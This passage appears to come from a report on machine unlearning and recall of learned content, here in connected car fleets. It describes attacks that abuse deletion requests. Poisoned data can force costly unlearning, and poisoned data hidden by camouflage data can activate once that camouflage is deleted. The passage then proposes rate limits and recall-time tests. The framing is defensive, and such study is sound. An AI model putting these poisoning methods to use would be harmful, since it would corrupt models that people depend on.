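Attackers can also misuse genuine deletion requests. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes poisoned data that trigger computationally intensive unlearning far more often than usual, which wastes computing time much as a denial-of-service attack does. Marchant and colleagues study attacks on certified unlearning. In another attack, the attacker submits poisoned data together with camouflage data that cancel out their effect, so the model behaves normally until the camouflage is deleted. A repository should therefore limit how many recalls one participant can request, and test a model's behaviour after every deletion, even when the request looks legitimate.

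Finally, the operator should set a maximum recovery time and test whether it can meet it. If the number of cars picking up a falsehood each day doubles every 3.8 days, that number could almost quadruple during a recall that takes a week. The operator could release a harmless test lesson, such as an invented name for a test track, then recall it and measure what share of cars still retain the name after a day and after a week. It should also test cars that never downloaded the lesson, because any that have the name must have received it through an exchange that the download history did not record.
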